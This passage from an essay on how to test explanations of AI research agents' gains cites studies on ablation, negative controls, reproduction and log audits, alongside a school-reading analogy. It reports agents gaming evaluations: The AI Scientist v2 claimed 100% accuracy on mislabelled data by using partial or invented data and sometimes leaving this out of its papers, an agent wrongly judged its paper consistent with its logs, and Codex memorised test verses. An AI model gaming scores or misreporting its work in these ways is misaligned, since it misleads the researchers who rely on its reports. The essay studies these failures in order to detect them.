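Agents occasionally design such tests well. *EurekaBench* (2026) quotes one testing its explanation that a change in a four-cell circuit acted through the cells' conductance and not their voltage. The agent added inhibition and enough excitation to cancel its effect on voltage, which stayed the same to within 0.0001 millivolts.

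Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, used blocking to test whether a research agent's result depended on its experiments. They gave fresh agents the same model and starting information, but withheld the first agent's history and all new measurements. In each of two tasks, none of 96 fresh agents matched the original score. With 99% confidence, the chance that another such attempt would succeed is therefore at most

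1 − 0.01^(1/96) ≈ 4.7%

However, the score was for a table of 16 numbers, and the original agent entered its eight measurements directly, while the fresh agents had only two measured values. The test therefore shows that the measurements mattered, but not how well the agent reasoned from them. When new agents could take measurements, they matched the original score in only 9 of 30 runs on one task and 16 of 30 on the other.

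A test that blocks a proposed mechanism can easily block the wrong thing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) studied attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. Researchers often ablate a head by setting its output to zero. Huang found existing code that applied the zeros only after the model had mixed the outputs of all its heads, so it did not remove the intended head. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the effects of removing each head correctly. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

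A score can also fall because the intervention did general damage. Huang chose five heads using half of the examples, then tested them on the other half. Removing them typically cut the model's probability for the correct word by about a third, compared with 3% for random sets of five heads. These heads clearly mattered, but it was less clear that they mattered especially for this task. They showed only a weak advantage over random heads in how specific their effect was to the task (p = 0.078), and this became weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). The school should likewise compare cancelling reading aloud with cancelling an irrelevant activity that would disrupt lessons as much. It also needs a score that can fall. GPT-2 small got every arithmetic question wrong, so no ablation could lower its accuracy.

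Lin and Liu (2026), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, warn that researchers who block a step to test an explanation usually assume that they know all the routes to the outcome and that blocking one won't activate another. If teachers who can no longer read aloud replace it with something equally good, the gain will remain even though reading aloud had produced it.

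Lin and Liu examined ten papers on the internal workings of AI models. None had a section stating such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Lin and Liu also report finding no such section in a second audit of 30 papers, but the people who classified those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed one in the main text.

### Running the whole procedure where no effect exists

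Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, used a negative control to test an agent based on GPT-5.2-Codex. They gave it 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, they ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on data in which they had shuffled every column separately to destroy any relationship between columns. They also made changes that shouldn't affect a good analyst's answer, such as adding irrelevant columns or stating a strong prior belief in the question.

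A "yes" passed if the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and the answers differed enough from those on shuffled data. They measured the difference by drawing a curve of each set of answers and calculating the area under both curves:

overlap = ∫ min(real, shuffled)

An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers are entirely separate, and 1 means they are identical. The limit was 0.2.

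Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one, about schools' student–teacher ratios, passed only the first. The agent's average answer for that dataset was 55.8, a mild "yes", but with an overlap of 0.28 its answers were too similar to those it gave for noise. A question about mortgages had a lower average, 53.5, but passed with an overlap of 0.10. Someone who ran the agent only once could have got a "yes" for any of the 11 datasets.

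When the agent answered yes on shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. Asking an agent how stable a conclusion was helped little. On shuffled data, its estimates of stability correlated at only 0.18 with the results of the other runs.

Kamitani and Shirakawa stress that a control must include every stage at which people select results. If the school had picked the best of 20 programmes, it would have to test 20 sham programmes and keep the best. To find out how much evidence the explanation provides, its staff would also have to explain the sham winner without knowing it was a sham, and outsiders would have to judge how convincing their explanation was.

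Shuffling data can't detect the effect of format practice, because format practice really does raise scores. Detecting it requires a control that keeps the suspected shortcut and leaves out the target. The school could give some classes worksheets in the test's formats but with arithmetic questions in place of reading passages. If their reading scores rise by 6 points, most of the gain has an explanation other than better reading. This control is imperfect, because pupils have to read the arithmetic questions.

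Some studies report that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. As a control, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained a model on harmless but unusual examples, such as unpopular tastes in art. An AI judge still classed 5.9% of the model's coherent answers as misaligned. A similar rate after training on bad examples would therefore be weak evidence that their badness was responsible.

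### Rebuilding the method from its explanation

If a written explanation contains everything that produced a gain, another team that hasn't seen the original code or materials should be able to rebuild the method from it and get a similar score. A much lower score suggests that something missing from the explanation contributed. This test might have exposed Codex's memorised verses, because a program built from a description of its general method would not have contained the verse numbers typed into the code. But a gamed gain passes if the instructions include the shortcut. For example, another school that follows the reading programme's manual, including its worksheets, will get the same 8 points.

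A failed rebuild is often weak evidence, because rebuilding is hard. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers. When the original researchers had released their code, data and trained models, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. When they had released no code, the best agent reproduced 15%. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. People did better in an earlier project that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, reproducing 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code.

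These rates can show roughly how much a rebuild should change someone's mind. Suppose a correct explanation leads to a successful rebuild 15% of the time with agents and 64% with people, and an incorrect one 5% of the time with either. Starting from even odds:

| Who rebuilds it | Probability the explanation is correct after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 75% | 47% |
| People | 93% | 27% |

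The 5% is invented, and some of the papers that nobody could reproduce may have been wrong. A failure would also be more informative if the agents were stronger than these four. Ning and colleagues note that an idea's rank against others can change with the implementation, so several rebuilds are better than one. In *RECLAIM*, each attempt could use up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, or about $192 of computing at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assumed.

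A thorough assessor needs to reproduce a result as well as read the code behind it. *Beyond the Text* (2026) points out that reproducing the result can't show whether the original code followed the stated method, and that reading the code can't show whether the results are right.

### Reading the logs and code

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help in detecting flawed research. They examined projects by two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four flaws: badly chosen benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misuse of metrics, and reporting only the best of several results. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. An AI auditor judged each project from the paper alone, or from the paper, logs and code.

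| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

When the auditor had only the paper, it did little better than guessing. When it had all the materials, it was 2.6 times as likely to flag a flawed project as a sound one. That is useful, but if only 10% of projects were flawed, about 78% of the flagged ones would be sound. The test may also have been easier than real auditing, because the researchers had inserted some of the flaws and altered the logs to match.

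In one experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so no honest method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs. According to the logs, it had used part of the data or invented a new dataset. A reader of its papers could have missed this because they sometimes didn't mention it.

*RIDAR* (2026) includes a checklist for comparing an agent's report with its records. Among other things, an auditor checks whether the numbers match, whether the conclusions mention failed runs, and whether an experiment that isolates the cause supports each causal explanation. Someone other than the agent should do the audit. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes an agent that judged its paper and code consistent although the parameters in the paper differed from those in the logs.

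The school's equivalents of logs are lesson plans, timetables and the worksheets themselves. An inspector who found forty hours of practice in the test's formats would have good reason to doubt an explanation that mentioned only reading aloud. But logs contain only what someone recorded, so they may not show that a model saw the test questions during its original training, or that a teacher coached pupils informally. Outsiders also often can't get them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that 83% of research-agent systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds and records needed to repeat a run.

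### A plan for when nobody can measure reading

Suppose nobody can measure reading ability directly, and the school has only its 8-point gain and its explanation. It can still list what each account predicts about things that people *can* measure:

| Observation | If pupils read better | If pupils learned the formats |
|---|---|---|
| A new reading test in the old formats | Scores rise | Scores rise |
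| Spoken summaries of an unfamiliar passage | Summaries improve | Little change |
| The old questions without their passages | Little change | Scores rise, because pupils can still eliminate silly answers |
| History and science papers with long texts and written answers | Scores rise | Little change |
| Multiple-choice arithmetic with few words | Little change | Scores rise |
| Later years, at a school with different tests | Most of the gain lasts | Most of the gain disappears |

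Any of the observations except the new reading test could help to decide between the accounts. The school should write down its predictions before anyone collects the data, and someone without a stake in the programme should do the marking.

Suppose the school predicts that its pupils' history marks will rise by more than those at similar schools. If this has an 80% chance of happening when pupils read better and a 10% chance when they have only learned the formats, and the two accounts start at even odds, then a success gives

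P(better reading) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%

If the prediction fails, the probability drops to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, so the school took a real risk by making it.

A second successful prediction with the same chances would raise the probability from 89% to about 98%, but only if the two results were independent under each explanation. They might not be, because history marks and marks in later years could both rise if the school had admitted more able pupils. Suppose that, once the first prediction has come true, the second has a 90% chance of success if pupils read better and a 60% chance if they don't. Its success then raises the probability only to 92%. Randomly assigning schools to the programme would address the difference in pupils, but the comparison between formats would still be necessary.

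Each account may also explain part of the gain. If 2 of the 8 points came through reading, a test in unfamiliar formats, marked on the same scale, should show a gain of about 2 points. A result from one school, with a standard error of 3 points, couldn't distinguish that from no gain. Averaging the results of nine similar schools with independent errors would reduce the standard error to 1 point, which would begin to distinguish a 2-point gain from zero.

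### Objections and replies

Several tests may all miss the same error. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a method of reconstructing images from brain activity that was built around a particular set of image features. When researchers used the same features to match reconstructions to the right pictures, they succeeded about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but a comparison of pixels gave a result near chance. The remedy is to choose tests that can fail for different reasons, as spoken summaries and history papers can. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a system for working on open research problems, a fresh agent checks the solution without seeing the program that scored it, so it can't copy a bug in that program. If both agents use the same model, though, they may still make the same mistakes.

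Agents can also learn to pass a test they know about. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that a test loses its value as evidence when developers optimise against it, at least if it is based only on outputs that the system controls. A test should therefore stay out of training and selection, and assessors can choose its details at random after the explanation is fixed. If the school knows only that the new test will use two of ten possible formats, it will have to prepare pupils for all ten, and may find it easier to teach them to read. *Infinity Machine* also has an agent try to construct invalid solutions that the scoring program would accept, which can reveal a weak test before anyone relies on it.

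Noise can make a correct explanation fail a test, as Eulig's data show. At 25 metres, where few photons arrived, the correct prediction that muons produce the larger share of early light failed in 11 of 26 runs. The mistaken explanation, based on the muon's long track, predicts a larger spread of arrival times for muons, which failed in only 5 of 26. A reviewer who used one run at 25 metres would have been more likely to reject the correct explanation than the mistaken one. At 10 metres, the correct prediction held in every run, and the mistaken one failed in 10 of 25. Noise also affected one of the seven cases that Eulig's checks caught, since the reversal that counted against the agent disappears when all the runs are combined.

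Reviewers can reduce the risk of rejecting a true explanation by first checking that one would usually pass the test, then repeating the test. They should also judge how strongly a failure counts against the explanation, rather than treating it as an automatic refutation.

The most practical objection to these tests is that they take too much time and computation. Rewolinski and colleagues needed 2,200 runs for 11 questions, and independent rebuilding can take weeks of skilled work. But most of their verdicts settled within five runs, and only the three most ambiguous datasets needed many more. Not every gain needs an explanation that has passed such tests, either. Eulig accepts that ordinary held-out data are enough when people will use a method only in the conditions where they tested it. The most demanding tests are most worthwhile when people want to use a method elsewhere or can't measure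 its target. Even then, they can start with quick tests, such as giving pupils the old questions without the passages, which would take the school one lesson.
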